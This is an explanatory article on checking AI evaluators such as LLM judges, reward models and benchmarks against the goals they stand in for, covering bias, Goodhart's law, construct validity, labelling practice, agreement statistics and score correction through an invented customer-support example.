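# Checking an AI evaluator against its real goal before deployment: methods and organisational obstacles

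## What a proxy metric is and how it can part from its goal

Validating an AI evaluator means checking an automated score against the result that people want from an AI system before using the score to make decisions. Developers rely on such scores because a system can produce far more output than anyone could read. The score may come from a language model that grades answers, a program that runs generated code against tests, or a dashboard that counts thumbs-up clicks. Developers use these scores to choose which version to give customers, to decide whether a version is good enough to release, or to determine which behaviour training reinforces. Each use assumes that a higher score goes with a better result, but sometimes it does not, and the score alone does not show when.

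### Terms and kinds of evaluator

The *goal* is what a team wants its system to achieve, such as solving customers' problems. Observing the goal directly is usually slow and expensive, so teams instead use a *proxy metric* (or *proxy*), a cheaper score that they can compute for every output. The *evaluator* is whatever produces the proxy. A *goal label* is a costly judgement of a single output, which the team trusts as its reference for the goal. An *audit* compares the evaluator's scores with goal labels before anyone acts on the scores.

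Other papers use different terms for these ideas. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026), which is about search engines, distinguishes "apparent" from "actual" effectiveness, with "gold" assessments as the reference. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses the term "oracle" labels. An oracle need not be a person, and the paper's own benchmark uses another model, GPT-5.

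Five kinds of evaluator account for most of what teams use.

| Evaluator | How it works | What the score stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A language model reads another model's output and grades it | The verdict of a careful person reading the same output |
| Reward model | A model trained on human preferences gives each output a number, which then steers training | What people would prefer if someone could ask them about every output |
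| Test suite | Programs run the output, or inspect what it changed, and return pass or fail | Software that does its job |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks comes with a scoring rule | Ability at the wider class of work that the tasks represent |
| User metrics | A log counts clicks, ratings or return visits | Value to the user |

These kinds of proxy overlap. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a benchmark for coding systems that takes its tasks from issues in open-source projects and scores answers with test suites. The kinds also tend to fail in different ways. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based checks as fast and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form, and model-based graders as flexible but in need of calibration against people. User metrics can diverge from the goal too, though they are easy to mistake for it because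 they come from real people. Thomas and colleagues give examples: Netflix tuned its recommendations towards clicks and did not get the subscriber retention it wanted, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained partly on thumbs-up signals, flattered its users.

Suppose a company answers its customers through a chat assistant, and its engineers have a new version that they believe is better. Support staff can check whether a closed conversation solved the customer's problem, but they cannot check every conversation. The engineers therefore have an AI judge read each one and mark the answer "solved" or "not solved", and they want to keep the version with the larger share of "solved" marks. That share is the proxy. A staff member's finding on one conversation is a goal label. When the judge and the staff member disagree about an answer, the team has a *divergence case*. It is a *false pass* if the judge accepted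 an answer that did not solve the problem, and a *false fail* if the judge rejected an answer that did.

### Four sources of the gap

Some of the disagreement is random error. A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons between pairs of answers on 29 tasks, and two small OpenAI models reversed their verdicts about 14% of the time. For one of them, the rate reached 56% on one reasoning question. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended questions gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. These rates may not carry over to a newer judge, because the models are older and the OpenAI pair ran at a setting that allows a lot of randomness. The tendency for verdicts to change on borderline cases will probably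 hold up better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a specialised grading model five times over the same material. About 3% of its verdicts on one set changed, all of them on cases where the model's average probability of a pass was within 0.1 of 0.5.

More data is a simple remedy for random error. In the invented example, flips that affect both versions equally pull a high "solved" share towards the middle and shrink the difference between the versions, but they do not reverse the order if the team scores enough conversations.

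Steady bias is worse, because more data only makes the wrong answer more precise. A biased judge favours some feature of the output that has nothing to do with the goal. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (such as headings and bullet points) and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge would call a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B +0.40, while GPT-4o came closest to neutral at +0.10. Better readability does not seem to explain the preference. In a subsample of only 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

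In the same experiment, the direction of length bias depended on the judge. Llama favoured the longer of two equivalent answers (+0.44), while Claude slightly favoured the shorter (−0.12). The judges showed almost no preference for whichever answer came first, a bias that earlier studies had stressed. A team therefore has to measure the biases of the judge it uses rather than rely on earlier studies, even recent ones.

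Running the judge again will not reveal this sort of bias, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Its scores have to be compared with an outside reference, which works best when that reference is consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated the responses that two judge models also scored, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. When human ratings correlate this closely, human inconsistency can hardly be the main explanation for a large disagreement between the judge and the people.

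A proxy may also leave out part of the goal, as the non-profit evaluator METR found with a coding benchmark. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers rejected many for poor code quality, some for breaking other code, and some for failing to fix the problem. Their judgements were a noisy reference, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR adjusted for this and still found that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. It does not treat this result as a limit on what models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of them dates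 from 2025. The study does show that a change could pass the tests without being fit to merge, and the benchmark scored only whether it passed.

A customer-support judge can easily have the same gap. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the judge in the invented example reads only the conversation, it cannot check whether a promised refund arrived. Making the judge more consistent or less biased would not help, because it would still lack that information.

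### When the relation itself changes: Goodhart's law

The three sources so far can all be present in a fixed system, even when nobody is trying to raise its scores. A proxy that tracks the goal reasonably well under those conditions may stop doing so when the system changes. Suppose the long answers in the company's old version were long because they walked the customer through the fix, but a new version writes long answers to everything. Length no longer indicates quality, so a judge that relies on it becomes less accurate even though the judge itself hasn't changed. Landesberg and Narayan describe a common failure in which a team compares two configurations, ships the one its judge scored higher, and finds that users hate it. They attribute this to judges' bias toward long, elaborate responses.

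A proxy tends to part further from its goal when a team selects or trains outputs for high proxy scores. The strength of this selection or training is called *optimisation pressure*, and the tendency of proxies to fail under it is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this remark to AI. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells the standard example, in which the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty on rat tails, and rat catchers took the tails and let the rats go to breed.

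David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways in which this happens into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises in terms of proxy and goal:

- *Regressional*: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the highest scorers owe part of their score to the difference. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play.
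- *Extremal*: hard selection reaches outputs unlike any that the team has seen, where the old correlation no longer holds.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal go together without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers the supposition that informative answers run long; a reward model might then learn to reward length, and selection on its score would yield longer answers of the same quality.
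- *Adversarial*: someone games the proxy on purpose, as in Hanoi.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and treats benchmark scores and training rewards as related cases of this problem. It warns that when a score rises and quality does not, the symptom alone does not identify which of the four categories applies, and that each category needs evidence of its own mechanism. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), whether strong optimisation merely stops helping or does harm depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

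### Why a high score cannot reveal the gap

An evaluator passes some share P of a system's answers, and some share G are actually good. A scoring run measures only P, not the gap P − G. When P rises, the system is producing more answers that the evaluator passes, but G may be rising, flat or falling.

In 2024, for example, as Thomas and colleagues recount, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz knew that a shared evaluation exercise for search systems would use a language-model grader, and entered a system that re-ordered its results according to that same grader's output. The system rated well because the grader was judging an ordering based on its own output. Nobody could have told from the rating whether the re-ordering helped searchers.

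Adding a second proxy is only a partial safeguard, because two proxies can agree by sharing a mistake. Thomas and colleagues mention a relevance score and users' clicks, both of which may depend on whether key words appear in a page's title. If both rise, only the title may have improved. Using several dissimilar proxies lowers this risk without removing it.

So somebody has to measure G output by output, on at least a sample. Comparing the two averages is not enough, because false passes and false fails can cancel out, leaving P equal to G even when the evaluator gets many individual answers wrong. Goal labels are the best reference available, but they contain errors too. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which human assessors agreed with themselves only 76–85% of the time when shown two near-identical documents for the same information need. A stricter question is whether a measure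 captures what it claims to measure at all, which researchers call *construct validity*.

### How much gap a decision can bear

No evaluator matches its goal exactly. The mismatch matters if it would change what the team does. Ranking two versions is often the use that tolerates the most mismatch, because only their order has to be right, and a bias that raises both scores equally doesn't change it. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model it tested as a judge of spoken answers favoured longer ones. The ranking of systems was still reliable, because the bias mainly affected near-ties and gave no particular system an advantage. It would not have been reliable if one system had been much wordier than its rivals and close to them in quality.

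Whether a judge can rank two models reliably also depends on how far apart their scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran its judge ten times over the same samples. The run-to-run uncertainty was small compared with the full spread of model scores, but about as large as the typical difference between neighbours in the table. Such a judge can separate strong models from weak ones, but *MÖVE* advises against reading the ranking as a precise order.

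Judging whether a version passes a threshold places a stricter requirement on the scores than ranking versions does. If the company will release a version only when it solves some fixed share of problems, a judge that overrates every version equally can let a bad one pass. According to Landesberg and Narayan, a ranking requires corrected scores that keep the systems in order, while a claim about a system's level of performance requires the average error to be zero on that system.

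The most demanding use of an evaluator is supplying a training reward. Training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, regardless of why they scored well, so a type of false pass that is rare today can become common. Overall agreement on ordinary outputs offers little protection against this change.

The invented team only wants to choose between two versions of its assistant. Its judge could be good enough for that choice and still be unfit to support a public claim about how many problems the assistant solves, let alone to train the next version. The evidence for a judge should fit how the judge will be used. Thomas and colleagues report that at Microsoft, pairwise comparisons support experiments and accuracy on single results supports debugging.

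### The order of an audit

To begin an audit, the team writes a definition of "solved" precise enough that two people would apply it the same way, and names the decision the judge will inform. It then collects goal labels on a sample of conversations and compares them with the judge's marks, counting false passes and false fails separately. A random sample will contain few rare failures, so the team next probes for them, for instance with long answers that solve nothing. The team records each divergence case in a *failure log*, with its apparent cause and what was done about it.

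The steps so far test the judge only on current outputs. The team therefore repeats the comparison under changed conditions, with fresh labels on the new version and on outputs selected for high scores. It decides only after this whether to use the judge, restrict it to a narrower purpose, repair it or drop it. Sometimes the judge was right about a disputed conversation and the goal label was wrong, and the team has to return to its definition of "solved".

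## Turning the goal into labels the proxy can be checked against

Goal labels can be no clearer than the definition behind them. In the invented customer-support example, two members of the support staff use the seemingly clear definition "the answer solved the customer's problem" to label a conversation in which the assistant correctly explained that the company does not refund opened software. One marks it "solved" because the answer was right and complete, while the other marks it "not solved" because the customer still has no refund. No judge could agree with both labels, even though neither staff member was careless.

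### From a claim to a rubric

The team first writes down the claim that the score has to support: "On ordinary customer conversations, the new version solves more problems than the old one." This means the team must sample ordinary conversations, not just the hard ones that reach a supervisor. It must also compare the two versions rather than only measure how well the new one does, and give answers no credit for being friendly.

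"Solves" is still too vague to label, so the team breaks it into observable parts: whether the assistant answered the question the customer asked, whether it got the facts about products and policy right, and whether any action it promised took place. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends measuring the components of a broad ability separately and stating which aspects a test leaves out. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems whose creators attribute the difficulty to reading comprehension as well as logic, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show which of the two a model lacks. Similarly, a "not solved" label alone doesn't show whether the assistant missed the question, got a fact wrong or promised an action that never took place.

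Different parts of the goal may need different assessors. An experienced support agent can tell whether the assistant got the refund policy right, and a program can check the payment records for a promised refund. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners used a tool for building evaluators, and five did not trust their own marks on some criteria, such as a word limit, that code can check better. The engineers who built the new version are a poor choice of labeller, at least if they know which version wrote which answer.

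The team writes these decisions into the rubric, with examples of awkward cases. In the invented team's rubric, a correct refusal counts as "solved" if the assistant also told the customer about any alternative the company offers. A correct answer to a question the customer did not ask counts as "not solved", and so does a promised refund that never appears in the records. The refusal rule depends on what the company wants, and another company could reasonably decide the opposite. If the team cannot agree on the rule, more labelling will not resolve the disagreement.

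### What the score can be evidence for

A clear rubric is not enough to make the judge's score good evidence for the claim. Psychologists faced this problem when they built tests for qualities they couldn't observe directly, such as personality, and their work produced the idea of construct validity. Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as a broad concept with several parts, each of which sets a different requirement for the customer-support judge.

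*Content validity* means that a measure covers the relevant parts of the goal. The judge lacks content validity if it never checks promised actions, and the audit lacks it if the sample contains no billing disputes. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict how well a language model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

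*Criterion validity* is agreement with a standard the team trusts. The standard may be available now (the staff's findings on the same conversations) or later (whether customers write in again). *Convergent validity* means that the score rises and falls with other measures of the same thing, such as a short survey asking customers whether their problem is gone. *Discriminant validity* means that the score does not follow things it isn't meant to measure, such as the length of an answer. *External validity* means that the result holds in other settings, such as another language or the weeks after a product launch.

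How much of this a team has to establish depends on what it wants to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a score can support one claim but not another. A team needs more evidence the further its claim is from what it measured. It also matters whether the claim is about something observable or an abstract quality, such as reasoning or helpfulness, which the paper calls a construct. For the invented judge, the paper's scheme works out roughly as follows.

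| Claim | How it relates to the judge's marks | Evidence it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| The new version earns more "solved" marks | Same thing | The sample covers ordinary conversations, and the result recurs in other weeks (content, external) |
| Support staff would find more of its conversations solved | Another observable thing | In addition, the marks agree with staff findings on the same conversations (criterion) |
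| Fewer customers will write in again | A later outcome | In addition, the marks predict repeat contacts (criterion, in its predictive form) |
| The new version is more helpful | An abstract quality | In addition, a definition of helpfulness and its parts, agreement with other measures of it, and no link to mere length or politeness (construct) |

Salaudeen and colleagues apply their approach to GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. A claim that a model can answer questions of this kind mainly needs good coverage and some check on other question formats. For a claim about scientific questions in general, human experts' scores provide an outside standard, but the GPQA paper contains no evidence that accuracy on the test predicts later performance elsewhere. The claim that a model can reason in general has the weakest support, because the GPQA paper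 does not compare the test with other tests of reasoning and a model might do well from memorised knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are subjective, but the approach is still useful to a team with a mediocre evaluator, because the team can often keep the evaluator and narrow the claim.

They also ask what happens when people act on a score, which they call consequential validity. For instance, managers could do harm if they took the judge's score as proof that the assistant can replace the support staff.

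### How often benchmark builders justify their measures

Published benchmarks give some idea of how often evaluators come with this kind of support. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported results for language models. The team also checked GPT-4o mini's screening against human labels on 50 articles, and it had an F1 score of 84%, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and misses.

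One reviewer coded each article with a fixed questionnaire about what its authors set out to measure, their tasks and scoring, and their claims. Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they measured, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have little help in judging whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

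The 53.4% is probably the most worrying of these figures for anyone who uses someone else's benchmark as an evaluator. The count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it provides little information about the private judges that companies use internally. Its codes are also uncertain, because experts with a detailed codebook disagreed a good deal about what the articles contained. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the articles again, the average agreement was 0.524 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect.

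### Labelling the same conversations more than once

The invented team should also expect disagreement, which it can see only if several people label the same items. Three support staff therefore label the same 50 conversations without seeing the judge's marks or one another's. All three agree on 41, and they discuss the other nine. Three of these disagreements come from mistakes, such as overlooking a message, and whoever made the mistake corrects the label. In four, the rubric had no rule for the situation, so the team writes one and rechecks the labels it affects. In the last two, both marks remain defensible after discussion, so the team records both.

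A majority vote on all nine would have been quicker, but it would have hidden the four gaps in the rubric and made the two open cases look settled. The team also keeps the original marks, because they show how much people agree before they talk. For most of the remaining sample, one person will label each conversation alone, so those labels will be about as reliable as the original marks and less reliable than the discussed ones.

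### Criteria that change as people read

Shankar and colleagues found that writing new rules halfway through labelling is hard to avoid. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria, drafts checks for each one (either short programs or prompts for a judge) and picks the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. They studied nine industry practitioners who worked with language models, most of whom used the tool on a prompt that picks out named entities in 100 tweets. The practitioners worked out their criteria by marking outputs, even though they needed criteria to do the marking. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*.

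Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and sometimes reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by rejecting any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink the rule on hashtags after noticing that some outputs kept the hash sign while others gave only the name. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. One person twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

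Drift can make a definition better or worse. The support staff might learn from their reading that correct refusals deserve credit. They might also start to accept half-answers because the assistant produces so many, which would move the reference closer to the system it is supposed to check. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be either kind of drift. The study cannot show how common each kind is, because it had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, mostly working on a task that was not their own.

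One participant proposed a partial remedy: "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." The invented team's 50 shared conversations serve this purpose. But participants who marked outputs before choosing criteria still refined their criteria afterwards, so an early batch reduces drift without ending it. Salaudeen and colleagues, writing a year later, describe validation in general as a process that people repeat as they discover failures and new uses.

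To keep drift out of its comparison, the team should label the two versions' answers in mixed order, record which edition of the rubric each label follows, and relabel the affected conversations when a rule changes. If the staff instead labelled all the old version's answers, relaxed a rule, and then labelled all the new version's, the relaxed rule would look like an improvement in the assistant.

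### Items with more than one right rating

Some items have no single correct rating, however long people study them. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* explains that an instruction can be ambiguous, because it lacks the context needed to tell what the writer meant, or vague, because nobody has properly defined a central concept such as "stereotype". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people must still choose one rating for such an item.

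In a hypothetical case, many people read the same support conversation. Of these, 40% think only "solved" is right, 30% think only "not solved" is right, and 30% find both reasonable. The form allows only one answer, so if the last group splits evenly, 55% mark "solved" and that becomes the label. Across repeated runs, an AI judge's assessments fall into these three groups in the same proportions, but it always marks "not solved" when it rates both answers as reasonable. It therefore marks "solved" in only 40% of runs, and its majority verdict is "not solved". The audit counts a disagreement, although the judge and the people differ only in how they break ties. A judge with quite different assessments can also match the label because of how it breaks ties.

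Single marks cannot show whether raters found both answers reasonable. A 55 to 45 split also arises when 55% of raters firmly think "solved", 45% firmly think "not solved" and nobody finds both reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, single choices are not enough to recover the full range of opinion unless the form has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option would be enough, if raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

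Their alternative is to let people and judges tick every rating they find reasonable. The ticked ratings form a response set. The auditor works out what share of raters ticked each option. In the invented case, 70% tick "solved" and 60% tick "not solved". The best judge is the one whose shares come closest to the raters' shares across all items, for instance by mean squared error. Whoever uses the judge decides afterwards what to do with the open cases. A content moderator might remove a comment if half the raters find "toxic" reasonable, while the support company might count a conversation as solved only if few people find "not solved" reasonable.

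Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. At worst, judges chosen through single ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen through response sets. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxic comments under response sets but the second worst under single ratings.

The toxicity result, however, depends on an assumption. The data contain only single choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have ticked "toxic". In an analysis of five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first when they set that share at 20% or less, and Mistral Small when they set it at 30% or more. At 30%, Mistral Small's decisions to keep or remove a comment matched the human ones 84% of the time and Claude's 55%. At zero, Claude's matched 61%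 of the time and Mistral Small's 6%. These models are old now, but a newer judge would not remove the uncertainty, because it comes from the human labels. A team that has only single-choice labels has to ask some of its raters again.

Better forms can save labelling work. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form that covered every case produced judges as good as three ratings per item on a form that did not. The method needs a fixed list of answers, so it does not suit continuous scores. The invented team adds a third option, "both defensible", for cases like the two left over from its shared batch. Where the company has a clear preference, as it does about refusals, a rule in the rubric is simpler.

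### What disagreement does to an agreement score

Errors in the labels limit what a judge's agreement with them can show. Suppose every conversation has one correct mark and a staff member gets it wrong 10% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with the staff member on only 90% of conversations. A judge that is also wrong 10% of the time, independently, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the staff member would agree on 100%, and so would rank above the perfect one. Statistics that allow for chance agreement don't solve this problem, because they use the same fallible labels.

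The rate at which staff agree with each other is a useful benchmark for the judge, but a judge can exceed it. Two people who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, agree on 82% of conversations, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. If a judge agrees with the staff more often than they agree with each other, it may be more careful than they are, or it may share one of their biases. Someone has to read the disputed conversations to find out which.

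Label errors can shift totals too. eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* describes a simulation in which 70% of the images showed pets, but the estimate from error-prone human raters averaged 64%. An error rate of 15% in both directions would produce this drop, since 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64. At that rate, raters miss more pets than they wrongly report, because most of the images show pets.

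### When the labels are themselves a proxy

Even if the three staff members agreed on every label, they could base their labels only on what they could find out by the time the conversation closed. The company's real goal may be that customers don't come back with the same problem, or that they renew their subscriptions. In that case, a staff label is a prediction of whether the goal will be met. It is still a proxy, though presumably a better one than the judge's mark.

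The team can test the forecast against what customers later do. Salaudeen and colleagues list studies that follow real-world outcomes over time among the ways to establish criterion validity. The invented company could wait two weeks and then compare the share of customers who wrote in again after conversations the staff had marked "solved" with the share after those marked "not solved". If the two shares are about the same, the labels don't measure what the company cares about, and neither will a judge that reproduces them perfectly.

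Repeat contacts are also an imperfect standard. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against standards that omit part of what matters or pick up outside influences, and repeat contacts do both. They miss customers who give up and never write again, and they can count customers whose problem was solved but who write in about a different one. Repeat-contact figures also come too late to help choose between today's versions. The invented team therefore keeps the staff labels as its reference and claims only that support staff would find more of the new version's conversations solved. It claims nothing about repeat contacts until it has followed some customers.

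## Measuring agreement and correcting the score

Once the invented support company has a rubric and goal labels, it can measure how often its judge is right. It can then use the judge's measured errors to estimate how many problems the assistant really solves. Neither result is reliable if the team used the same labels to build the judge.

### Dividing the labels

Teams build most judges by trial and error. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, advises having an expert mark outputs pass or fail and write a critique of each. The team puts some of these examples in the judge's prompt, compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, and rewrites the prompt until the two agree well enough. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but if the team keeps reusing one set of labels, the measured agreement will overstate how well the judge matches the expert on new outputs.

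One reason is that a judge with a conversation and its label in the prompt can copy the label. The other is that a team that tries many prompts and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with the staff on 80% of all conversations, and the team scores them on a sample of 150. Each score has a standard error of about three points, so if the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would show about 85%. Prompts for the same judge usually share errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still a small-scale example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

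The invented company therefore divides its labelled conversations into three parts. The 50 that three staff members labelled together supply the examples for the prompt, since the staff have already discussed the awkward ones. Another 150 are for revising the prompt. The last 400 are the test set, which the judge marks once, after the team has stopped changing the prompt. If the team revises the prompt again after a disappointing result, it needs newly labelled conversations for the next test. The team also keeps all of a customer's messages about one problem in the same part, so that no near-copy of a test conversation gets into the prompt.

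### Four numbers from one table

The 400 test answers come from the version of the assistant that customers use now. The team has set aside the few that staff marked "both defensible" and reports them separately. The invented results are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff label: good | 266 | 14 | 280 |
| Staff label: bad | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | 314 | 86 | 400 |

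The judge and the staff agree on 266 + 72 = 338 answers, or 84.5%. A judge that passed 78.5% of answers at random would agree with the staff on 0.785 × 0.70 + 0.215 × 0.30 = 61.4% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this chance agreement by dividing the judge's agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.60.

The *true-pass rate* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 266 / 280 = 95%. The *true-fail rate* is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 72 / 120 = 60%. Medical statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. The judge passes 314 of the 400 answers, so it puts the assistant's success rate at 78.5%, while the staff put it at 70%.

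The judge accepts 40% of the bad answers, which are the ones the company most needs it to catch. Its agreement with the staff is still as high as 84.5% because most of the answers are good and the judge usually recognises those. A program that passed everything would agree with the staff 70% of the time.

Agreement also doesn't show which way the errors go. The next table compares the invented judge with three others that make the same number of errors on the same 400 answers.

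| Judge | False fails | False passes | Agreement | Kappa | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's judge | 14 | 48 | 84.5% | 0.60 | 78.5% |
| Balanced | 31 | 31 | 84.5% | 0.63 | 70.0% |
| Lenient | 0 | 62 | 84.5% | 0.57 | 85.5% |
| Strict | 62 | 0 | 84.5% | 0.68 | 54.5% |

Kappa is little help here, since the strict judge has the highest kappa of the four even though the success rate it reports is 15.5 points too low. More generally, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that whenever the agreement rate is at least as high as both the true success rate and the true failure rate, the judged success rate can be too high or too low by the full share of disagreements. If nothing else is known about the errors, a judge with 84.5% agreement can be trusted to rank two systems only when their success rates differ by more than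 31 points. To rank systems a point or two apart, it would need agreement above 99% on each system.

Real judges showed the same pattern. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it, and individual annotators matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Even so, some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. Llama 3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure like kappa.

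Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an earlier version but dropped it because of known theoretical problems. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, while Scott's pi uses the average of the two. For the invented judge, both come to about 0.6. In their study, Scott's pi separated the judges better than plain agreement did, but judges with a pi above 0.8 were still up to 5 points off on some models.

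Their rankings were much more accurate. A rule that only checked whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in the response had a pi of 0.64, yet it put the nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, because its errors were consistent across models. The judges in that study are long out of date, but newer judges can also rank models correctly while getting their scores wrong.

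### Correcting the judged rate

The two error rates are more useful than agreement because they show how the judge turns a true success rate into a judged one. If G is the share of answers that are good, the judge passes

P = true-pass rate × G + (1 − true-fail rate) × (1 − G).

For the invented assistant, this is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.785. Solving for G gives the correction:

**true rate = (judged rate + true-fail rate − 1) / (true-pass rate + true-fail rate − 1)**

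With the invented numbers, (0.785 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.385 / 0.55 = 70%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. On the 400 test answers, it necessarily returns the 70% that the staff already knew, so it is useful only for answers that nobody has labelled. Suppose the company's judge marks 10,000 more conversations from the same weeks and again passes 78.5%. The raw score gives 7,850 solved problems, and the corrected estimate is 7,000.

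The formula also shows when a judge overrates a system. Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge tends to overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. The company's judge switches from overrating to underrating at a true solve rate of 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. It would score a system that solves 50% of its problems at 67.5%, and one that solves 95% at about 92%. It therefore makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version solved 80% of problems instead of 70%, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judged rate would rise from 78.5% to 84%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 10.

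The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the unlabelled answers as on the labelled ones. This can fail even for one assistant if the mix of conversations changes, for instance if more answers are long and the judge misses more bad answers when they are long. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, and correcting each group's score before combining the scores. The assumption is more doubtful for a new system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where using the same error rates for two models reversed the comparison between them.

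The labels for the correction must also come from the test set. If the company instead calculated the true-fail rate from the labels it used to revise the prompt, and got an inflated 75%, the formula would return 76% instead of 70%, leaving most of the judge's bias in the corrected figure.

### The uncertainty in the error rates

The judge's marks on 10,000 conversations give a 95% confidence interval of 77.7% to 79.3%. This narrow interval excludes the true rate of 70% because it accounts for chance in which conversations the judge saw but not for the judge's errors. If the team applies the correction and treats the error rates as exact, the interval is 68.5% to 71.5%. That is still too narrow, because the true-fail rate was estimated from only 120 bad answers. A true-fail rate anywhere from about 51% to 69% would fit those labels reasonably well, and putting these two values into the formula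 gives corrected rates of 64% and 74%.

Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes all three sources of uncertainty. In terms of the quantities above, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − G)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + G² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

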